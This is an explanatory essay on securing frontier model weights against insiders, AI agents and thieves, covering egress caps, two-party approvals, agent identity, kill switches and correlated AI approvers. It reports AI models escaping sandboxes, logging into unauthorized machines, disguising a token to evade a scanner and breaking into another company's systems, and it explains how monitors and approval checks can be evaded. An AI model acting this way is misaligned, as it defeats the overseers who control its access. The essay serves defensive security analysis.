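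Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He objected because he thought Anthropic wasn't keeping a specific promise it had made.

Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to everywhere its models run, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the standard because the policy's May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would back such a plan. For models at that level, he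 mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think this scenario added much to that risk.

Much of the argument was then about what "insider" meant. Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at partner companies who had authorized access, and he cited a US government definition that seemed to support him. Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

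Karnofsky then added that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka pointed out that, on this reading, a data center manager with physical access to the machines but no authorization to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the standard requires protection against him. Karnofsky agreed that such people were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

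Another participant gave a technical reason to believe this. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even the most privileged employees have no mechanism for reaching customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centers would need to resist physical attacks, which he took as a sign that current ones fall short.

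Habryka made the stronger argument about wording, since Karnofsky eventually accepted that unauthorized cloud staff were in scope. Whether Anthropic met the standard therefore depends on the hardware and the partners' controls, and outsiders can't inspect either. His critics were more convincing about likelihood, because a theft backed by executives would probably be a felony and would require many people who could report it to stay silent. A bribed technician acting alone seems more plausible, and the Nitro design should be most useful against that threat.

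Anthropic has since replaced the standard, so compliance with it is mostly a historical question, but the physical risk remains. A technician who attaches a device to a server makes no request that an Anthropic employee could refuse. Anthropic requires its partners to have insider threat protections, audit logs and penetration tests. Stronger measures would include hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory, a rule requiring two people in the server room and, given the NSA audit, perhaps locks on the racks.

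### Egress limits

Egress limits are the main backstop for most of these gaps, because a cap on outgoing data works the same way whether the approver was careless, corrupt or bypassed.

The time needed for a theft is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds,

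or a little over nine days. The table gives the time for other speeds, and for a thief with a compressed copy a tenth of the size, the minimum reduction that RAND advises developers to assume.

| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
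| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Whether nine days is enough depends on how quickly the security team notices the leak and cuts it off. If the team might take 30 days to notice a slow leak, the cap has to be below about 3 megabits per second for a one-terabyte model and about 0.3 for the compressed copy. A developer that detects thefts within a day can set the cap 30 times higher, so better monitoring also allows faster connections for legitimate users.

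Any cap on outgoing data must also leave room for customers' answers. A service that sends out a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, uses 32 megabits per second, so a 10-megabit cap would cut off most customers. A thief using all of that bandwidth could send out a terabyte in about three days. He is more likely to hide the theft among the answers, and if he can use only 1% of the traffic without anyone noticing, he needs more than nine months. The developer should therefore put the tightest cap on connections that don't carry answers, and have software check that the other connections carry only answers.

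Anthropic reported that building the limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Unusual bandwidth use can trigger an automatic block.

The cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and it may not restrict cloud staff who control the network equipment. It has to cover all routes together, because ten connections capped at 10 megabits each can let out 100 in total. Developers also sometimes need to send the weights to a new data center at full speed, so somebody can lift the cap. Lifting it should require at least two people, and preferably a change to physical equipment.

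### The cost to researchers

In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find her. The researchers estimated that second checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the whole hospital and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. In the 2026 trial, independent pairs took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than single nurses.

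For an AI developer, the time lost to approvals depends mostly on which actions need them. If 50 researchers each request two sessions a week, and an approval takes as long as the nurses' checks, the approvers spend about 11 hours a week on the 100 requests. If each request takes half an hour to be approved, the researchers spend longer waiting, a total of 50 hours a week. That is 2.5% of their working time if they can do nothing else in the meantime.

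If the same researchers each ran 20 experiments a day and needed approval for every one, they would make 5,000 requests a week. Handling these would take approvers about 530 hours, or 13 people working full time, and an approver who handles 75 requests a day is unlikely to read them all carefully. Approving every experiment would therefore be slower and less safe than approving sessions.

The hours spent on approvals don't capture every drawback of requiring them. A researcher who has to justify every look at the weights may stop following up odd results, including some that would have led to useful findings. One of Schneier's readers predicted that NSA staff would find quicker ways around the new procedures. Anthropic wrote that its stricter code review hadn't significantly slowed its engineers, but it gave no comparable assessment for two-party control. It could publish the median wait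 for an approval and the share of requests that approvers refuse, and neither figure would help an attacker much.

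## What changes when an AI agent asks for access?

The engineer whose server is producing garbled output might ask an AI agent to find the cause and leave it to work unsupervised. The agent's access depends on the account it uses. If it runs under her login, it has all her permissions, including any access to the weights that a colleague has just approved. If it has a machine identity, it has to request access in its own name. The model that drives the agent doesn't need approval to use its own weights, because the servers it runs on already hold them in memory.

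### Working under an employee's login

When an AI agent uses an engineer's login, the approval looks normal. The engineer authenticates, a colleague grants her two hours on the weight server, and the agent in her terminal uses the session. The colleague thought he was admitting a person he knew, and the log has her name beside every command. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agents and identity, warns that an agent on a local user account can impersonate the user and has all of the user's access. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something. If the weights leaked, the company would struggle to tell whether the engineer, her agent or an intruder had copied them.

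The access an agent inherits can extend well past its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work for long periods, then withdrew from internal use because it misbehaved. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks with new safeguards. In one replay, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines in its owner's part of the system, without a good reason. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, but failed to get in. The new monitoring missed this, though OpenAI rated the incident low in severity. Nothing separated the agent's permissions from its owner's. If the owner had had an open session on a weight server, the model might have tried to use that too.

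Outsiders can exploit the same inheritance. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They started with a flaw in how OpenAI's community forum processed uploaded images. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of those people was an OpenAI employee whose Codex environment was connected to the repository. The researchers used that connection to propose one harmless change, then stopped without reading any source code. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the researchers first reported it.

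The researchers got into the repository through a connection that existed so an agent could do its job. They didn't try to reach any weights, and no agent at OpenAI misbehaved. Erik Avakian, a former government security chief whom Plumb interviewed, advises companies to start with the credential an agent uses and work out everything it can reach. For weights, this would mean finding every agent that can run under the login of someone on the access list. A developer could also accept approved sessions only from workstations without agent software, which would force agents to request access in their own name.

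### Giving the agent its own identity

NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. Much of the technology exists. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, gives a running program a cryptographic identity. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, uses tokens that specify what the holder may do. A token for the engineer's agent could let agent 4417, acting for her, read the error log on one server until 3:15 p.m., without giving it any of her other permissions. If the agent starts a helper, the helper should get no more permissions than the agent has, and preferably fewer. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to narrow permissions in this way along a chain of people and agents.

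An approver then knows that a program is asking, which program it is, and whom to phone about it, but it is still hard to decide what access the program should get. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set the least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The engineer's agent might need only one log file, or it might find halfway through its task that it has to compare two copies of the weights. Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, and how to bind its identity to a human's when a person has to approve.

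NIST asked for public comment on these questions but has not yet turned the answers into guidance. Its paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") still listed the project as soliciting comments, although the center had released a summary of the responses. Companies are going ahead in the meantime, and OpenAI says it uses agent identity, sandboxing and other controls to run persistent agents internally.

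### What each step assumed about a person

A developer that gives agents their own identities could send the agents' requests through the same approval process as everyone else's. But each step of that process relies on something true of employees that may not be true of agents.

#### The key

A physical security key usually requires a touch, so a successful login shows that somebody was at the laptop. When an agent works in a session an engineer has already opened, her touch shows only that she was there at the start. An agent with its own identity can use a secret stored in its machine's hardware, which shows that the request comes from a particular program on a particular machine.

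A developer can therefore still protect against stolen credentials when an agent asks for access, by choosing the right kind of credential. NIST warns against bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and points to protocols that also make the sender prove possession of a secret key. But an agent's credentials don't prove that a person is present, so a developer that wants this proof for a dangerous action has to make the agent's owner touch her own security key at that moment.

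#### The justification

An employee who wants to steal the weights has to invent a fault that a colleague might look up, and put her name to it. An agent can write a convincing reason in seconds, and if the approver refuses, it can write another. Take the earlier assumption that an honest approver lets one bad request in five through. If an agent can submit a rejected request again and approvers judge each version afresh, its chance of success after three tries is

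1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%,

and after ten tries it is about 89%. A person who came back ten times would worry her colleagues long before that. The approval software has to supply this suspicion for agents, by attaching a refusal to the whole task. The next request from the same task, or from another agent with the same owner, should go to the approver who refused, with the earlier versions attached.

An agent can also be sincere but wrong about why it needs access. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a log file or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If an attacker wrote in the error log that the repair required a copy of the weights, the engineer's agent might ask for one. Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent such attacks and how to limit the damage afterwards.

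Relying less on the agent's written explanation would help. The approver could require the number of an incident that the monitoring system opened automatically, the exact program the agent wants to run, and a list of the files the program will read. However persuasive the agent is, it can't change an incident record it has no permission to edit. Reading the program takes more skill than reading an explanation, but the approver learns what will happen rather than what the agent says it intends.

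#### The time limit

A two-hour limit on access restricts a person because people work slowly. Suppose an engineer runs one command a minute and an agent runs one every two seconds. Before access expires, the engineer can run 120 commands, the agent can run 3,600, and 20 agents sharing the grant can run 72,000. OpenAI has a real example of what an agent can do in less than two hours. It had told its long-running model to post the results of a coding benchmark only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it), found one, and posted the results on GitHub.

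Plumb notes that GitHub's access tokens for connected applications expire after an hour. This helps against a thief who finds an old token, but it hardly limits an agent that is already at work. Limits on actions suit agents better. A grant could allow one named program to run three times, read two files and return at most a megabyte of data. It could end as soon as the agent has used it up or the time runs out.

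The company should apply these limits to the owner as well as to each agent. RAND's example quota was one gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher. If a researcher ran 100 agents and each had its own quota, 100 gigabytes could leave every month, enough for a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model.

Limits on single actions also miss violations spread across several actions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled the token while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that it had to judge what a sequence of actions was leading to, and built a monitor that reads the whole record of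 a task and can pause the task. One reader of NIST's post raised the same problem about approvals, saying that authorization happens at one moment, but an agent may later switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal.

#### The fear of being caught

An employee who steals weights risks losing her job and possibly going to prison, but an agent faces neither risk. A developer can threaten to shut an agent down or retrain it, but it is hard to know how the agent would respond. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the worry that a model might try to preserve itself to finish its task, and weaken the oversight that could stop it. In that case, a threat of shutdown would encourage the behavior it was meant to prevent.

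A named human owner restores some of the deterrence. Because she will have to explain what her agent did, she has a reason to give it a clear task and narrow permissions, and to avoid leaving it running unattended for days. But her incentive doesn't affect what the agent does when she isn't watching. It also weakens as she takes on more agents, because an owner with 30 agents can't follow them all, and her manager will find it hard to blame her for one bad command among thousands.

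Fear of dismissal helps keep employees within their permissions, but a company has to rely mostly on training to keep an AI model within its own. If that training fails, the company can withdraw the model from everyone at once, as OpenAI was able to do when its long-running model turned out to look for ways around its limits. This works because every copy is the same model, which also means that a trick that fools one copy may fool a thousand.

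### How many requests can people read?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has 30,000 agents running at once on its internal systems. Most coding tasks need no access to weights, so only a small share of the agents would ask for it. If 1% of the agents made one request a day, people would have 300 requests to read. At five minutes each, that is

300 × 5 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours a day.

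Three people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else couldn't quite keep up. The table shows how quickly the load changes with the assumptions.

| Share of 30,000 agents that make requests | One request a day each | One request an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (30 agents) | 2.5 hours of approval a day | 60 hours |
| 1% (300 agents) | 25 hours | 600 hours |
| 10% (3,000 agents) | 250 hours | 6,000 hours |

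If 1% of the agents each made one request an hour, the company would need 75 full-time approvers. Having that many approvers would also defeat the purpose of a short access list.

A company is more likely to keep the approvers it has and let them hurry. If two people can each spare four hours a day, 300 daily requests get 96 seconds each. NIST calls the result consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on multi-factor login, in which a thief who has the password sends repeated prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Agents that ask too often unintentionally train people to do the same.

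Approving a plan instead of each step can cut the load. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person reviews a set of actions in advance and the agent then works without interruption. For the garbled server, the plan might be to read the error log, compute a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) for the weights, compare it with the correct one, and report back. Software can block any action that isn't on the list. But the list has to be specific, because an entry such as "run diagnostic commands" would allow almost anything.

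The checksum example suggests a better approach, which is to remove agents' need for direct access to the weights. An agent looking for a damaged copy only needs to know whether two fingerprints match, and a small program that the security team has checked can compare them without giving the agent a session on the server. RAND's interfaces for researchers follow the same principle. If developers build enough of these tools, an agent that still asks for direct access is doing something unusual, and a person can spend half an hour reviewing the request. Copies, exports and changes to the access rules should be rare enough that people can decide on every one.

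### Weights that are already loaded

None of this applies to the model's use of its own weights. An agent's tools usually run on one machine and the model on another, called an inference server. The agent's software sends text to the server, which uses the weights to calculate a reply and sends it back. The model can't recite its weights, just as a person can't list the connections in her brain, and sending it text doesn't give it the file that contains them. To steal the weights, an agent would still have to break into the inference server or persuade someone to give it access.

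An AI agent inside the company may not need to steal the weights. An outside thief wants a copy so that he can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An agent that could start more copies of the model on the developer's own machines, outside the usual monitoring, would have much of what the thief wanted without moving the weights file. A control on access to that file would not detect this, so the developer needs a control on who may use the model and for what.

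*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November 2026 that covers its research computers. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software gets an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends this number to the inference server, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

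If a person or a monitoring system stops a job, Control Room marks the job's number as terminated and the servers refuse further requests. This takes up to 35 seconds because the servers reuse recent answers instead of checking with Control Room each time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,500 more tokens before being stopped, or a few pages of code. If Control Room itself breaks down, the servers refuse all requests. This is the safer way for approval software to handle an outage, and OpenAI has accepted that a fault may therefore stop its research.

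Putting the check in the inference servers makes it harder to avoid, since researchers constantly rewrite the code of their own jobs but few people change the servers. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a terminated job may keep running without the model. A script that an agent has already written could go on copying files, so someone also has to revoke the job's credentials. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures for how often it has used the system. Control Room controls who gets output from a model, so it doesn't stop a program on the inference server from reading the weights directly.

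### Code that an agent writes

An AI agent could reach the weights through the ordinary release process. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the software that serves a model to customers. The agent edits a copy of the code, which requires no access to the weights. A reviewer accepts the edit, and the new version is then run on every server that has the weights in memory, with that server's permissions. If the agent has hidden a function in the code that sends the weights out in small pieces, the function will run without anyone being asked to approve access to the weights.

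A researcher could do the same with ten lines in a training job, but agents write far more code than any researcher. In July 2026, Transformer cited Anthropic's statement that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal code a hundredfold in six months. The people who review code for any software that runs beside the weights are therefore also deciding who gets access to the weights, whether or not they are on the company's access list.

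How a company counts reviewers matters more when AI agents write code. RAND's rule for SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Usually an engineer writes a change and a colleague reviews it, so two people have normally thought about it. But if an agent writes the change, the engineer who assigned the task may not have read the result, and the colleague may be the only person who has. To keep the same protection, a developer should require agent-written changes to sensitive code to have two human reviewers who don't rely on the agent's summary.

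Human reviewers may not have time to examine each change carefully. If agents multiply the number of changes by five and the number of reviewers stays the same, a reviewer who had half an hour for each change will have six minutes. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) list this shortage of review time among the weak points they found in a generic AI developer. They based the example on public documents and assumed that the company had most of the usual safeguards, including some form of multi-party control over the weights, monitoring of agents, and human review of agents' code. They then applied hazard-analysis methods used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Because the company is invented, the findings show where to look for problems but don't establish that any real developer has this one.

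Carlucci and colleagues also noted that reviewers judge one change at a time, so nobody may notice what many small changes add up to. One edit might let a diagnostic tool read a server's memory. A week later, another might send the tool's output to a shared log folder, and a third might raise that folder's size limit. Each edit has a sensible explanation, but together they give the weights a way off the server. The published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues examined identify the systems that enforce access rules, but not who writes the rules or tracks how they gradually change.

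Some developers also have AI systems review code, which adds review capacity, but it's unclear whether a model can be trusted to check a model. A more modest step is to reduce the amount of security-critical code. OpenAI keeps its internal code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects. GitHub can require particular reviewers before a change takes effect, but it can't restrict which folders of a repository an account may read. Avakian told Plumb that code with really different security needs may belong in separate repositories. If the software that runs beside the weights were small and separate, two people could realistically read every change to it, and agents could write freely elsewhere.

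### Keeping agents outside the enclave

The draft SL5 standard takes a similar approach, with stricter isolation. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write and run research experiments, and require those experiments to run outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The model itself runs inside an enclave because it needs the weights to produce output. Its text leaves through the enclave's narrow connection, and the code it writes runs on other machines. The draft allows those machines to run code that hasn't been through full human review, so that research can move quickly.

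The ban on interactive coding inside the enclave stops an agent from exploring a weight server, just as it stops an engineer. It also focuses review on the tested and signed programs that enter the enclave. But much AI research needs the weights. Training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's inner workings must happen in the enclave, so an agent that invents a new training method can try it freely on a small, unprotected model but must wait for testing and signatures before trying it on the frontier model. A laboratory that wants to automate its research will face most of the delay at this step and will be tempted to shorten the tests.

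Signed programs can also be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that present-day AI chips have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by chaining together operations that are each authorized. As one remedy, they suggest allowing only larger, fixed blocks of operations that developers have verified can't leak data, alone or together. Preventing these attacks is more urgent with AI agents than with human attackers alone, because an agent that can try thousands of combinations is well suited to finding one that people overlooked.

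The draft counts misaligned models as an insider threat but includes no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this, argue that defenses against such models overlap substantially with defenses against hostile states, and expect later versions to address the threat more directly. The argument is fairly convincing for theft, since a narrow connection restricts a model and a spy equally. It is weaker for sabotage, because a spy has to get into the laboratory, while a model that writes the laboratory's experiments already has access and could falsify results or plant flaws without leaving the confined environment. Developers also can't vet an agent using the draft's five tiers for personnel, which depend on disclosure forms, interviews and reports of foreign travel.

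### OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors

OpenAI also isolates its models, but relies more on monitoring once its staff start to use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the precautions into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary published the same week by the Chinese news site IT之家, frontier models in training have no live internet connection and run in sandboxes with restricted permissions, inside virtual machines (simulated computers that keep programs apart) and further network boundaries. OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, from which it concluded that sandboxes alone can't contain a highly capable model.

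An event on September 20 supported that conclusion. A model in training found a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to get limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring worked after containment failed, but one success doesn't show how often it would miss a more careful model.

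During internal deployment, OpenAI employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding systems and live monitoring. OpenAI monitors in particular for attempts to get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. The monitoring has to work well because an agent with this much access is more likely to get close to the weights than a model in a training sandbox.

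Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring worked in August. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When one flags something suspicious, automated investigators read the agent's actions and any available reasoning, checking for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI estimated that this added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. It had also reduced standing privileges in its research systems, so an agent has fewer privileges to inherit.

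OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for systems as fast as agents. Whether it is short enough to protect the weights depends mostly on the egress limit. In the hour that the two targets allow, a connection capped at 10 megabits per second could carry 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits per second, it could carry 4.5 terabytes, more than four times the size of the model.

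## Can an AI agent serve as the second approver?

Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review changes to code repositories that contain model weights and security software. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that Claude served "to augment our review of routine code changes", especially in less sensitive files. Claude also sped up re-review when an engineer slightly changed code that a colleague had approved. The word "augment" suggests that people still review the changes, but Anthropic didn't say whether Claude's approval could replace a required human approval.

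For access to the weights themselves, the same report requires authorization from "a second party", which could in principle be a program. The February 2026 risk report says "a second employee", which on any ordinary reading excludes Claude. At OpenAI, a model suggested narrower roles in AccessManager, but a person made the decision. None of these documents describes an AI system approving access to weights.

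### AI approval of agents' commands

AI systems already commonly approve individual commands from coding agents. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex usually works inside a restricted area and needs permission for riskier actions, such as changing files outside that area or contacting an external server. Until recently, users either clicked "approve" or turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue, which NIST calls consent fatigue, to the volume of prompts.

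OpenAI's alternative is a feature called Auto-review. According to its manual, also titled *Auto-review*, the reviewer "is itself a Codex agent" whose only job is to decide whether an action should go ahead. It reads a condensed record of the conversation, the first agent's tool outputs, and the exact action that agent proposes. It doesn't see the first agent's private reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent has to find a materially safer route or ask the user. Three refusals in a row interrupt the agent's work.

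*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's use of auto-review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720, and only three of the seven it refuses reach a person. The 99% approval rate is weak evidence of the reviewer's quality, because most requests are harmless and a reviewer that approved everything would have a rate of 100%.

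The more useful figures come from artificial test cases, in which the reviewer refused 90.3% of the harmful actions an overeager agent attempted, such as weakening a security setting, and 99.3% of those caused by certain kinds of prompt injection. But OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

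Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, sends each action to a classifier that blocks destructive or irreversible ones. It is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. If the engineer with the garbled server let Claude Code work in her approved session, a colleague would have approved the session, but an AI classifier would probably screen each command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session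 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The result comes from a company with a product to promote, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. They were also busy with other work, while someone approving weight access might see a few requests a day. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. A request for weight access is more like a plan, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for a careful approver. It may be about right for one who has to read hundreds of requests from agents.

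The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks where the extent of the user's permission was unclear. The classifier missed well over 17% of bad actions, the rate Anthropic had reported for real traffic, partly because it didn't check file edits. Most bad requests for weights would look more like these ambiguous tasks, because a thief is unlikely to ask to publish the file.

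Anthropic gives one example that is close to an access approver's job. Someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. A tired colleague might well have approved it, because the stated purpose was genuine.

### When both approvers miss the same request

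Suppose that two approvers each miss a bad request with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². The correlation r measures how far the misses coincide, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for approvers who always miss the same requests. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, it is

r = (P(both miss) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging gives the probability that a bad request gets past both:

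P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

| Correlation r | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If the two approvers' misses are perfectly correlated (r = 1), the second approver adds nothing. Correlation matters more when the approvers rarely miss bad requests. If each misses 10% of them, a correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the risk that both miss the same request, compared with independent misses. If each misses 1%, the same correlation multiplies that risk by eleven. A developer with two excellent AI reviewers should therefore worry more about what the reviewers have in common than about their individual scores.

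#### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model don't necessarily fail together, since they can have different instructions and information. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the separation of roles matters. The working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. This separation should help when an agent overreaches in trying to finish its task.

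Using a second copy of the same model as the approver helps much less when the flaw is in the weights. If training has left a model with a blind spot, or with an aim that its developers didn't intend, every copy shares it. The correlation between two copies' failures might be 0.4 for careless commands and close to 1 for a deliberate attempt to get the weights out (both figures are guesses). A developer should therefore count the copies as one party when guarding against deliberate attempts, even if they use separate accounts.

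Copies of a model may also be able to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. A developer that uses one agent to approve another's requests therefore has to test whether the two are isolated from each other.

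#### Models from different companies

Using another company's model seems to help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

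After adjusting for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about two percentage points in the group of 71 and seven in the group of 349. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Better models may therefore lower p but raise r, and the higher r would cancel some of the benefit of the lower p.

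The formula depends on how often both approvers fail, so the 60% can't be used as r. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. A bad access request has only one wrong answer, "approve", so two approvers who both fail always match.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a figure closer to r. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair of models. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. If approvers' misses were correlated to the same degree, two AI approvers that each miss 10% of bad requests would both miss about 8% of them, compared with 2 to 4% for two people with the same miss rate. This assumption is doubtful, because forecast errors vary by degree while an approver either catches a bad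 request or misses it, and nobody was trying to deceive the forecasters.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that models from different vendors also shared errors when judging agents' actions, the task most like approval. On one outside set of cases, three judges had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2%, while a set of hand-written rules missed 52.9% of what it should have caught. Rules fail for different reasons than language models do, so they are useful as an extra check, but these rules missed far too much to be the only one.

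#### Majority votes and vetoes

How a developer combines several AI approvers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

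On a legal question, nobody knows in advance which model to believe. An approval rule can avoid this problem by letting any single refusal block the request. If the legal questions were bad access requests, only 1.6% would get past all 15 models. The price is more refusals of good requests. If each model wrongly refused 5% of them, and these mistakes were independent, 15 models would block

1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

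of legitimate work. Two models would block just under 10%, which a developer might accept for rare actions such as exports.

#### A person and an AI

The correlation between a person and an AI matters most for weight access, because developers already have human approvers. Data from Anthropic's experiment can be used to estimate how much their misses overlap. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, and both missed 110.

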